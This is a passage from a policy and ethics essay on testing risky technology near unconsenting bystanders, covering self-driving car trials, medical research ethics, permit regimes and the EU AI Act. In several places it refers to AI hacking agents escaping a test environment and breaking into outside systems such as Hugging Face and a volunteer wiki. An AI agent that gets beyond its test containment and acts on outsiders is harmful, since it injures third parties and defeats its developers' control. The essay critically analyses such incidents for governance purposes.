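Medicine also offers little guidance here, because it has detailed rules for people who enrol in a trial but very few for outsiders whom the trial endangers. At a workshop at the US Office for Human Research Protections, recorded in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the bioethicist Seema Shah noted that the main federal rules on human research mention third-party risk only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants. According to *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, some other guidelines hardly consider bystanders, while others protect them more than the participants.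 A developer of self-driving cars that copied medical rules could therefore class pedestrians as bystanders and owe them almost no protection.

The standard-of-care principle protects pedestrians better, because a developer can follow it without asking for anyone's consent. In medicine, it has an exception for when evidence suggests that the new treatment is at least as good as the old one. A car developer could use the same exception by showing on a track that its system protected pedestrians as well as the factory braking did. Uber could hardly have shown this, given the one-second pause in its emergency braking.

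An AI agent's existing safeguards are those in the version that customers use. Reducing them, as OpenAI did in the test that reached Hugging Face, may be the only way to measure a model's full capabilities. But the developer then has to protect outsiders equally well by other means, such as cutting off every route to the internet.

### Whether the test uses the bystander

The usual reason for requiring consent is respect for persons. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* traces this to Kant's view that people have a duty to treat others as ends in themselves, and never merely as means. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, uses the same idea to argue that bystanders have a weaker claim to be asked than research subjects do. The argument runs as follows:

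1. Researchers use their subjects as a means of conducting the research and achieving whatever good would justify the risk.
2. Researchers must therefore normally obtain consent before exposing subjects to any substantial risk.
3. Researchers may expose bystanders to a similar risk, but they do not use them as a means.
4. Consent is therefore more often unnecessary for bystanders.

One way to see the distinction is to ask whether the research could go on without the person. A vaccine trial needs volunteers to produce results, but if a volunteer's flatmate moved out, the trial would continue as before, with one fewer person at risk of infection. The researchers have no use for the flatmate, who is only exposed to a possible side effect.

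Shah took the opposing view at the OHRP workshop. She saw no good moral distinction between third parties and research participants who do not consent, and thought that harm to third parties could be even more troubling, because people who don't know about the research cannot take precautions. Jonathan Kimmelman, another bioethicist, argued there that the founding principles of research ethics (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) also apply to bystanders. An injury is just as harmful to a bystander as to a research participant.

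Walen's distinction helps explain why the Zurich experiment on Reddit was wrong even if it harmed nobody, since the team used people's reactions as its data without asking them. But it excuses car developers less than it seems to, because they can also learn from the people they put at risk. If nobody had walked or cycled near Uber's test loop, the company would have missed much of what it went there to learn.

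By Walen's own reasoning, a pedestrian near a test car is closer to a research subject than the flatmate is. A developer might object that it needs pedestrians to be present but not in danger, since the ideal test hurts nobody. But the organisers of a drug trial also hope for no side effects, and they still have to ask for consent.

Hugging Face was more like the flatmate. OpenAI's hacking test did not need the company, so Walen's argument would weaken the case for asking for its consent first. But there was also more reason to keep the agents away from it, because a developer loses nothing of value by protecting outsiders its test does not need.

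### How much risk is acceptable without consent

Even if consent is unnecessary, the risk needs a limit. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health asked a working group whether to fund a study that would deliberately infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could consent and stay in confinement, but nobody knew how long they would remain infectious afterwards, and they might infect a sexual partner or a fetus. The group advised against going ahead. It wanted the risk to third parties to be close to zero, which the researchers could not promise, and it doubted that the study would be useful enough, since vaccine makers did not plan to wait for the results.

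Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who spoke about the case at the OHRP workshop, pointed out that "near zero" is stricter than the rule for participants whom researchers enrol without consent. US rules allow such enrolment only at "minimal risk", meaning a risk comparable to those of daily life. She contrasted this with negligence law, under which people may impose risks on others without consent as long as they behave reasonably. What counts as reasonable depends on the activity's value, whether a less risky way of doing it exists, and whether those exposed can protect themselves. She thought the choice between the two standards depended on whether research is special, as the present oversight system assumes.

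On a busy street, the daily-life standard can be more lenient than the negligence standard, although it looks stricter. Suppose 1,000 ordinary cars pass along a street each day and a developer adds one prototype that is ten times as dangerous as any of them. A pedestrian's total risk rises by only 1 per cent. The prototype could pass a test of minimal risk to each person, although no sensible authority would license a human who drove that badly. The negligence standard also requires the developer to consider safer ways of running the test. Uber could have kept two people in the car and Volvo's braking switched on. It did neither, and Herzberg had no reason to know that, so its test would probably have failed the negligence standard.

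Comparing a test's risk with the risks of daily life works even less well online. Criminals probe most computers on the internet all the time, but those attacks are already wrong and cannot justify another intrusion, even if one more would add little risk. Traffic is a fairer benchmark because most of its risk comes from legal driving.

### Risks that people impose on one another

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others. This right can be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. In traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

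A woman of eighty who has no licence and will never ride in an automated car still gains something from ordinary traffic, which includes her bus, the ambulance and the van that delivers her groceries. A road test offers her much less. Her street could become much safer if the cars become as safe as Waymo's, but she may die before such cars reach her town, or the developer may abandon its product. And, as with the pedestrian in Tempe, any later benefit to her would be just as great if the developer tested somewhere else.

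Hansson's principle therefore supports some ways of testing better than others. A programme that spreads its driving across many districts, compensates the injured and publishes its safety data gives the woman on the pavement something in return for the risk. If it instead circles her block for two years and keeps its data private, it gives her nothing in return and leaves her in the combination of roles that Hansson treats as ethically problematic.

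The main objection is that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system. Almost any test will pass if the system includes technological progress in general, since everyone has gained from some invention, but hardly any will if it includes only the test itself. A reasonable middle course is to consider the whole programme of tests in a given place, including its safeguards and compensation arrangements, and ask whether the people who live there could expect to be better off with it than without it.

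The victims of an AI agent's test seldom get anything comparable in return. The volunteers who ran the German wiki were not exchanging risks with OpenAI. A developer could partly compensate each owner by telling them which security weakness its agents had used, but the owner would probably have preferred to learn this without a break-in.

### The lives that delay would cost

Supporters of fast testing begin with road deaths, which number about 1.25 million worldwide each year, according to the World Health Organization figure in Monash University's submission, *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*. The submission notes that such a statistic opened every engineer's talk on driverless vehicles that its authors had seen. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for crashes by driverless vehicles may delay systems that would substantially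 reduce the danger.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. More than 39,000 people died in US crashes in one recent year. If automated cars eventually prevented half of those deaths, each day's delay to the whole transition would mean about 53 more deaths. The expected harm from almost any single test is tiny by comparison.

The security expert Schneier presents two medical comparisons in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and recalled that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. A co-author of a forthcoming book replied that a drug trial with so many deaths and injuries would surely have stopped. Several readers of Schneier's post objected that the number of deaths in a trial means little unless it is compared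 with the deaths among patients who did not get the drug.

The readers are right about how trials work, but their point also limits the neurosurgeon's argument. Researchers can stop a trial early only when they have results to compare. Waymo now has such results, and they are a good reason to let its service expand, but a new company has none for its prototype. The people in a drug trial, including those who get the placebo, also volunteered. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, whom Borenstein and colleagues quote, hold that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should become illegal once they are. Their rule applies to deployment, whereas a test takes place before anyone knows whether the car is safe enough to sell.

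The calculation also assumes that caution holds back the whole technology, but most safeguards cost one developer some money and leave its competitors free to carry on. Keeping a second employee in each car would probably have slowed Uber down less than the crash did. The harm from delay is therefore a poor argument for saving money on safety, even though it is a good argument for testing.

Hansson rejects the idea that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits exceed the total harm, because it treats one person's loss as if someone else's gain could cancel it. Supporters of fast testing might answer that the public cares too much about a victim with a name and too little about the thousands whom nobody will ever identify. This bias exists, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that societies spend far more to rescue known individuals, such as trapped miners,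 than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths, a difference that is hard to defend. But the people a test may kill have a claim not to bear the burden alone, and that claim does not depend on anyone knowing who they are. Before the test, they are as anonymous as the people it may save, as Elaine Herzberg was on the morning of 18 March 2018.

Developers of AI agents run hacking tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it, and skipping those tests could expose far more people to risk. That is a strong reason to run the tests, but it does not excuse a gap in the test environment that lets the model reach outsiders, because the developer can measure the model's abilities without that access.

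### Conditions for an experiment on society

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, approached the problem differently in 2016. He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and instead of relying on individual consent he proposes sixteen conditions for judging it:

| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Limit the harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The organisers monitor the experiment, can change or stop it, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and avoid weakening society's ability to recover. |
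| Do some good | Social benefits are reasonable to expect. |
| Respect people's choices | Somebody is clearly responsible for each stage. A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. The people exposed know about it, can influence it and can withdraw. |
| Share the burden fairly | Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or gain more. Risks and benefits are fairly distributed. The organisers can reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it. |

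Uber's test in Tempe met few of these conditions. Nobody at the company was clearly responsible for safety, residents had no influence over the test, and the state did not require an application that it could have examined. OpenAI's test failed the conditions on monitoring and containment. The list is more useful than a demand for consent alone because most of its conditions concern things a developer can change. But it does not specify how many conditions a test may fail, and the right to withdraw is as hard to apply on a street as consent is.

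Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, describes a dilemma for developers. They need to test with real people in a real city, but doing so is morally unacceptable until the technology has proved safe enough. He rejects learning from mistakes on public roads, however good the eventual result, and compares it to putting medicines on the market by trial and error.

His solution is the "special zone", which several Japanese cities, including Fukuoka and Tsukuba, have set up for robots. Only robots that have proved safe in the laboratory may enter. Signs mark the zone, people entering it receive specific information, and insurance may cover unexpected damage. The zones also give lawyers and insurers early data about accidents. Visitors who dislike the risk can stay out, which comes close to a real opt-out, but residents would have to move house. A developer can avoid this problem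 by choosing an area where nobody lives, but the test then becomes less realistic.

### What surveys can show

A developer cannot ask everyone for consent, and a national poll is a weak substitute because most of the people polled have never shared a street with a test car. Borenstein and colleagues call public acceptance of automated vehicles mixed at best, citing a Reuters/Ipsos poll from April 2019 that found Americans still did not trust the vehicles.

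In 2017, while several companies were testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, the cycling and pedestrian group Bike Pittsburgh collected about 1,100 survey responses from its members and the public. Penmetsa and colleagues analysed the responses in 2019 and found that people who had encountered the cars while walking or cycling expected greater safety benefits from them than people who had not. The researchers suggested that familiarity may have reassured them. But the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the city, and they answered before the 2018 Tempe crash.

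Even a perfect survey could not replace each person's consent. If 70 per cent of a neighbourhood approves of a test, the other 30 per cent are still exposed to it without having agreed. Respondents may also approve of the general idea without knowing how fast the cars will go or how many people will be in them. A developer can word the questions to encourage approval.

Surveys are better for finding out which conditions matter to people. A developer could ask whether residents have noticed the cars, which streets worry them and whether they know whom to call after a near miss. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) proposes a consultation process of this kind, in which developers and regulators learn from the public how self-driving vehicles should behave in their communities. The answers can improve a test, but someone with the authority to approve it still has to do so.

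### Substitutes for consent

Shah told the OHRP workshop that consent protects people's autonomy and interests, and that it gives them information, control and some reason to trust the researchers. No single substitute for consent does all of this.

| Substitute | What it does | Main weakness | On a street | When an agent contacts someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Lets people take precautions | The developer still decides | Signs and marked cars, which some people will miss | Easy to put in the first message |
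| Opt-out | Lets people refuse | The person exposed has to act | Only by avoiding the area | Easy for later messages, too late for the first |
| Community approval | Gives local people a voice | Binds those who disagreed | Possible through local meetings | Possible where a forum or project has people in charge |
| Elected authority | Makes somebody answerable to voters | May put investment before safety | Already common | Weak, since the recipient may live in another country |
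| Cap on risk | Protects people who never hear of the test | Relies on an uncertain estimate | Possible through limits on speed, hours and fleet size | Possible through limits on access, actions and numbers |
| Guaranteed compensation | Makes up for financial loss | Cannot undo a death or a loss of privacy | Possible through insurance | Possible if the victim can find out who is responsible |

Notice matters most when the danger is unfamiliar because, as Shah pointed out, people already know how to protect themselves from common risks but not from unusual ones. Notice does not always prevent harm, though. In research towards a cure for HIV, two participants infected their regular partners even though the researchers had counselled the partners. Notice can also shift the work of staying safe onto the person at risk. Borenstein and colleagues discuss proposals for cyclists to carry electronic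 devices that cars can detect, and for cars to make distinctive sounds. People will forget the devices, some cannot hear the sounds, and hundreds of cars making them at once would be confusing.

*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* considers two reasons why a community's permission might be necessary, one of which is risk to bystanders. But at the OHRP workshop, the philosopher Jonathan Herington listed practical and moral reasons why such permission is hard to obtain. Experts disagree about the size of the risk, residents disagree about what the benefits are worth, and nobody can inform everyone affected. No one without political authority can legitimately decide for the others, and the organisers cannot exclude people who object without stopping the study.

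An elected authority solves part of this problem, because democracies already have accepted procedures for making decisions when people disagree. The authority also needs to be willing to refuse permission for tests. Arizona's governor had a mandate from voters but also wanted to attract the companies, and the people most exposed to the test cars were a small part of the electorate. Herington suggested asking which kinds of risk individuals should be able to veto even when a majority approves, such as risks to their bodies. Nobody can exercise such a veto in practice on a street, which is a reason to keep the permitted risk low.

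A cap on risk protects even people who never learn of the test, and it would still be needed if they consented. Research regulations place no limit on the risks that consenting adults may accept, yet most review committees still regard some risks as too high, according to *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024). People who have not consented need a limit at least as much. The weakness of a cap is that it relies on a risk estimate, which usually comes from the developer. Hansson remarks that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. The cap should therefore apply to the top of the estimated range. As with rocket launches, it should cover both collective and individual risk.

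Compensation should be added to the other protections. If paying afterwards were enough, a rich developer could buy the right to injure people. But guaranteed compensation does make the developer pay for the injury instead of the victim, and gives it a financial reason to be careful.

The best available combination of measures for a road test is approval by an elected authority, a cap on risk, proven safeguards left in place, public notice and guaranteed compensation. These measures protect people's interests fairly well, but they protect their autonomy only indirectly.

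### When an agent can ask first

A developer whose agent will contact people can often ask their permission first, which a car developer cannot do. Staff can write to the same addresses the agent will use. The Zurich researchers could have done this, and a company testing a sales agent can recruit people who agree to take its calls. When asking is practical, the main excuse for relying on substitutes for consent no longer applies. The EU AI Act already requires informed consent for some tests outside the laboratory.

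Researchers sometimes cannot ask for consent without changing the behaviour they want to study. This was the case in the study behind *Examining the ‘cosmetics placebo effect’*, in which a student approached 626 people in a Pennsylvania town to ask for donations to the Red Cross. The researchers' college ethics board waived the consent requirement because it judged that this would not harm anyone's rights or welfare. The borough gave a permit, and the Red Cross authorised the collection. People faced a brief, familiar request that they could refuse by walking on.

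A professor of organisational behaviour wrote to 200 top restaurants claiming that a diner had caught severe food poisoning there, to see how the managers would respond. Daniel Nelson, a specialist in research ethics, described the case to the OHRP workshop. A chef or waiter could have lost their job over the false complaint. An agent that sends invented complaints, applications or bug reports creates the same danger, and can send thousands in an afternoon. A developer who wants to skip consent should have to show an independent reviewer that the contact is trivial, honest in everything that could affect the recipient's decisions, and impossible to study with volunteers.

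Asking for consent also has limits. A request is itself an unsolicited message, so a developer should send few of them, have a person write them and treat silence as refusal. The person who agrees may not be the only one affected. A clinic owner can let an agent try out the booking system, but cannot consent for the patients whose records are in it. The developer can avoid this problem by giving the agent a copy of the system with invented patient records.

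None of this helps when an agent escapes and reaches people its developer never expected, as OpenAI's agents did. The developer can't identify these people in advance, so it can't notify them or let them opt out, and no community or government can speak for them because they could be anywhere. Only a strict limit on what the agents can reach, and a guarantee to compensate anyone they harm, can protect them.

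## Granting permission for a test

Approval by an elected authority protects bystanders only if somebody examines the test before it starts. Places that allow road testing of self-driving vehicles differ in what a developer must show, who checks it and which permissions the authority can later withdraw. Prior approval is still rare for tests of AI agents, and the rules for road testing are the closest precedent.

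### Arizona asked for no application

When Uber began testing in Arizona, the governor's executive order of August 2015 allowed automated cars on the road with or without a person inside. According to the NTSB, the order's only condition about the automation was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the vehicle if necessary. The order did not require the state's transport department to ask developers for an application.

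The governor signed a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash. It required developers of cars with nobody inside to declare to the department in writing that their cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state if the driving system failed, and met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The department had no process for checking whether these statements were true. Developers with a person in the car did not have to send a statement and only had to obey the laws that apply to ordinary traffic. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not submit one.

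Arizona's order treated the person at the wheel as a sufficient safeguard. No state official asked whether that person would be alone, how Uber would check that they watched the road, or whether the company had switched off any of the car's own safety features. The governor had the power to stop the tests and used it eight days after Elaine Herzberg's death. Before then, he had no information from Uber that could have given him a reason to stop them.

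### What California requires

Under California's current rules, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, a developer goes through three stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the distance a vehicle must cover in each testing stage, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the testing rules.

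| Permit | Light vehicles must first complete | Vehicles over 10,000 pounds must first complete |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the intended operating limits | The same |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, up to 400,000 of them outside California |
| Commercial service | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Another 500,000 miles, without a driver |

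Such distances are too short to provide much evidence about rare and deadly failures, as the rule of three shows. A developer can also complete them sooner than it might seem, since 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. The stages are useful mainly because they require the developer to operate throughout its intended operating limits with a person ready to take over, and then give the state its records of collisions, hard braking and system failures, before it may remove that person.

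At every stage the developer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The description covers up to 14 subjects, including likely hazards, cybersecurity, safety management within the company and the response to a crash. Some of these would have applied directly to Uber's weaknesses, such as how changes to the vehicle affect its original safety features and how the tests cover dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. But the rules list both only as things the description "may include", so a developer that had disconnected the factory braking could leave that out unless the reviewer asked.

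The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has ten business days to tell the developer whether the application is missing any documents. It then reviews the contents and may use outside experts. Reviewers see a description of the evidence, but not necessarily the evidence itself. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single safety standard for automated driving exists, so the department asks developers to explain which standards and methods they used. This is a sensible way to handle a new technology, but a well-written description can hide a poor test. The DMV can ask applicants for driverless testing for more information, and a reviewer could use that power to check a few important claims against the raw results.

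The fees also suggest that the review is limited. An application for ten cars and 20 safety drivers costs $3,600, and each further set of up to ten cars and 20 drivers adds $50, so an application for 100 cars would cost $4,050. That would pay for only a few days of an outside expert's time. Unless the state pays for the rest of the review, its depth will depend on how many specialists the department already employs.

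The DMV may refuse a permit if the cars would pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define the term. Rocket companies, by contrast, must meet a numerical limit on expected casualties. A vague standard lets the DMV consider dangers that no formula includes. But two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same application, and bystanders cannot tell how much risk the state has accepted.

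People in the test area have little part in the process. Before testing without a driver, the developer must give local authorities written notice of the roads, dates, hours and number of vehicles. The testing rules give the authorities no veto, and the developer does not have to pass the information on to residents. Tests with a safety driver do not require this notice, so a Californian in Herzberg's position would have been no more likely to hear about the test than she was.

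### Changes that need new permission

A permit describes a test at one moment, and developers keep changing their systems. California requires new permission for driverless testing if the developer wants to do any of the following:

- change the vehicle's level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- enter a new geographic area
- change the days or hours of operation
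- remove or alter a restriction on the permit
- add a new make or model of vehicle

A developer applying for such a change must have driven at least 25,000 miles with a safety driver for a light vehicle, or 250,000 miles for a heavy one. It must also update its safety case.

Some of these thresholds are generous. A car with permission to drive at 25 mph could go up to 40 mph without triggering the speed rule. At 40 mph, its collision energy and braking distance would both be about 2.6 times what they are at 25 mph.

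The list does not include software. When a developer identifies its test vehicles to the DMV, it must state which software version each car uses, but installing a new version does not in itself require new permission. A new version can change how a car responds to pedestrians far more than an extra hour of operation in the evening would. However, developers update their software so often that a full review each time would halt testing. A better rule would require fresh review when an update changes how the system detects people, predicts their movements or brakes, and would let the developer check smaller updates itself and notify the regulator.

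### What the state can take away

California can now restrict a programme without shutting it down. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the hours, roads or weather in which they operate, or require a person in the vehicle under certain conditions. Before 2026, critics of a permit system could reasonably complain that a regulator had to either tolerate a problem or shut down the whole programme.

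The department normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit. It must act immediately if the testing poses an "imminent hazard", which means that severe injury is substantially likely before anyone can finish an investigation. The developer can demand a hearing. To resume testing, it has to explain how it has dealt with the problem.

Narrow restrictions make it easier for a regulator to act early, because a mistaken restriction harms the developer much less than a mistaken suspension. If cars have trouble with cyclists after dark, the department can end night driving in one district while the daytime tests continue. But the department might use a mild restriction when it should stop the test, especially if the developer is a large employer.

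### Britain and Germany

The United Kingdom lets developers test automated vehicles without a permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a safety driver or remote operator is ready and able to take control. In its code of practice for these trials, the government asks developers to prepare a safety case, publish a version of it and talk to local authorities and the emergency services. This advice goes well beyond what Arizona asked for, but it is not legally binding.

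The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a permit for passenger services, including trials. To run a taxi-like service, a company needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, and the national authority must consult the emergency services and road authorities. Local officials therefore have more power over an automated taxi that carries paying passengers than over a prototype with a safety driver, although the prototype may be more dangerous to the people outside it.

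Germany requires prior approval even for supervised tests. Under section 1i of its Road Traffic Act, a developer needs a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which also approves vehicles for sale. The developer may use the vehicle only for testing, and someone on site must supervise it constantly. The authority can attach conditions to the permit. One specialist body is therefore responsible for the whole country, whereas American developers can choose between states.

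| Place | What the applicant shows before testing with a safety driver | Who checks | What the authority can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2018 order | Nothing | Nobody | Permission to test, as in Uber's case |
| California, 2026 rules | Controlled tests, trained drivers and a description of the safety case | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | The permit, or part of it |
| United Kingdom | Nothing by law, though the code recommends a safety case | Nobody in advance | No permit exists to withdraw, but traffic law still applies |
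| Germany | That the vehicle and its supervision meet the conditions for a permit | The federal vehicle authority | The permit |

### The federal gap and the NTSB's recommendations

US states regulate drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, a division that works badly when the vehicle drives itself. Federal safety standards are "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. NHTSA can investigate a dangerous system and seek a recall, but it does not approve tests in advance.

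After the Tempe crash, the NTSB concluded that testing automated vehicles on public roads should require permission. It made six recommendations in November 2019. Their status below comes from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
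| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety report before or during road testing | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how developers monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
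| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of these measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving division | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the division |

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. More than six years after making them, it lists no acceptable response from either of the two authorities that could have required a review before a test like Uber's. There are still no federal requirements for managing the risk of road tests.

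NHTSA (2020) gave its reasons in a letter to the NTSB. It said developers did not agree on how to judge the safety of the information such reports would contain, and that voluntary publication was the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to class this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB evidently did not.

The regulator's concern about measurement was reasonable. There was no accepted test in 2020 of how well a car predicts a pedestrian's path, and an official who approves a report without being able to judge it may give the public false confidence. But an official can ask some of the most useful questions without such a test or a national standard for machine perception, such as whether anyone watches the safety driver and what happens when a person crosses outside a crosswalk.

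Voluntary reporting also left large gaps. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted safety reports to NHTSA, while California had issued test permits to 62. The NTSB found that the reports varied greatly in their subjects and level of detail, and that NHTSA published no evaluation of them.

### Calling a test car driver assistance

A permit rule that covers only automated driving gives developers a reason to claim that their systems are not automated. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a test permit. It argued that the cars needed constant human supervision and so did not count as autonomous under California law. The DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona within days.

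Uber was relying on an exception for driver assistance. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft that shows old and new wording together, includes the older rule, which excluded vehicles that could not drive themselves "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". Read literally, that wording exempts the systems that most need a review, because every unfinished system requires someone to monitor it. A developer could argue that its car did not need a testing permit because it was not yet reliable enough to drive unmonitored.

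Tesla has relied on the same distinction for much longer. Its "Full Self-Driving" software counts as Level 2, so customers can use it on public roads without Tesla holding a test permit for it. In 2025 Tesla also opened a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area under an ordinary charter licence, with human drivers using the supervised software. Like Uber's tests, this service has a person at the wheel while an unfinished system does much of the driving, near bystanders who have not agreed to it.

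California's adopted text drops the old exception and counts a vehicle as autonomous if it is capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 operation or "designed with the goal" of it. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media. A company that tells investors its cars will soon drive themselves will therefore find it harder to convince the DMV that they have only driver assistance.

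But the definition leaves room for argument. Its first sentence describes an autonomous vehicle as one that "is capable of" operating without human monitoring, and the phrase about goals comes only in the second. A developer could argue that a car which still needs supervision fails the first sentence, whatever its makers hope to achieve. The rules also define "testing" as operation by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees, which excludes ordinary customers. If the DMV decided that a consumer's car was autonomous, the manufacturer would probably need a commercial permit, and thousands of owners might have to stop using the software. That prospect would make a regulator reluctant to reclassify a product already on sale.

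A rule based on exposure would be harder to avoid. It could require a permit whenever a developer uses public roads to improve software that steers, brakes and accelerates through city traffic, regardless of who is legally driving. The review could be lighter for a mature product with few serious crashes, but the developer would still have to show who supervises the system, how well they do it and what happens when they fail.

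### Is review worth the delay?

Supporters of light rules argue that developers learn faster when they can start without waiting for officials, and that a state that welcomes them gains jobs. Uber's move from San Francisco to Arizona shows that companies respond to the rules. California barred heavy automated trucks until 2026, and the truck developer Aurora began its driverless service in Texas in 2025. Reviews that push tests to places with fewer safeguards may move the risk to other bystanders instead of reducing it.

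Permits have not driven the industry away, however. In January 2019, 62 developers held California permits and had accepted the state's conditions and paperwork. Many wanted to work near Silicon Valley, so a smaller state might have less success with the same rules. Some companies also value the certainty of a permit. In Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the truck developer Kodiak said that the 2026 rules provided regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight.

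The best evidence that a review can find gaps in a developer's application comes from Pennsylvania. After the Tempe crash, the state introduced a voluntary permit that required developers to describe their tests and their plans for managing risk. Six companies had applied by late 2019. The NTSB reports that none received immediate approval, because the state asked each for more documents or a clearer explanation. Even companies willing to volunteer for a review therefore left questions unanswered the first time. Some of the gaps may have been trivial, and the six applications do not prove that anyone avoided a crash.

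Pennsylvania also asked for a second person in any car tested above 25 mph, or better training for a driver working alone. All the developers there, including Uber, chose to use two people.

The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules made testing safer, and it did not claim that California's or Pennsylvania's system was the best possible. The case for review therefore rests mainly on what a competent reviewer could have found in Tempe. The reviewer would have needed only documents and a few interviews to learn about the disconnected braking, the lone safety drivers and the lack of a plan for jaywalkers. A delay of several weeks would have been a minor burden, but delaying a mature system with a good record by a year might lead to deaths. The length of the review should depend on how much is unknown about the system and how much harm it could do.

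California's rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, promised to challenge the rules in court, and that leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn them. The firm also notes that some equipment requirements may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

### What the EU AI Act says about testing

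The EU AI Act is the most developed general law on testing AI systems, but its permit rules fit the agent incidents of 2026 poorly. The version the EU adopted in 2024 treats tests in three ways.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a company puts the system or model on the market or into service. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies to that work. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

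Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes where a developer and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time. The plan can include tests in real conditions. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox, but only for certain high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The developer has to submit a plan to the national authority and obtain approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. (Amendments that the European Commission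 proposed in November 2025 would extend these tests to more kinds of product.)

The approval rule is stricter than Arizona's but weaker than California's because an overworked authority can approve a test by doing nothing. The rule on reversal is good for bystanders. A company can reconsider a job application that its software wrongly rejected, but nobody can fully reverse what an agent does when it sends an email or copies a stranger's data. A strict reading of the rule would therefore keep many agents from acting on outsiders during a test.

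On the most natural reading, the consent rule in Article 61 leaves out bystanders, as most rules for medical research do. The developer must obtain informed consent from the "subjects" of the test, who may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Act defines a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions". A job applicant whose application goes through the software being tested participates. Someone whose records an agent reads on a server it was never supposed to reach does not participate in any ordinary sense, and a company such as Hugging Face is not a natural person. People who unknowingly argue with a test agent on a forum are a harder case, because a court might decide that they participate, given that the test depends on their replies.

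Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents would not have needed approval under Article 60. A general agent that writes code or looks up medical spending is not in a high-risk category just because it can cause harm. The developers could also say that they never meant to test in real conditions. OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the test environment, and the law defines real-world testing as a test that somebody deliberately runs outside one. An accidental escape that affects the real world is therefore not clearly a real-world test.

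### The Commission's inquiries

The EU requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could cause large-scale harm, and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

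It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to the tests because of its research exclusion.

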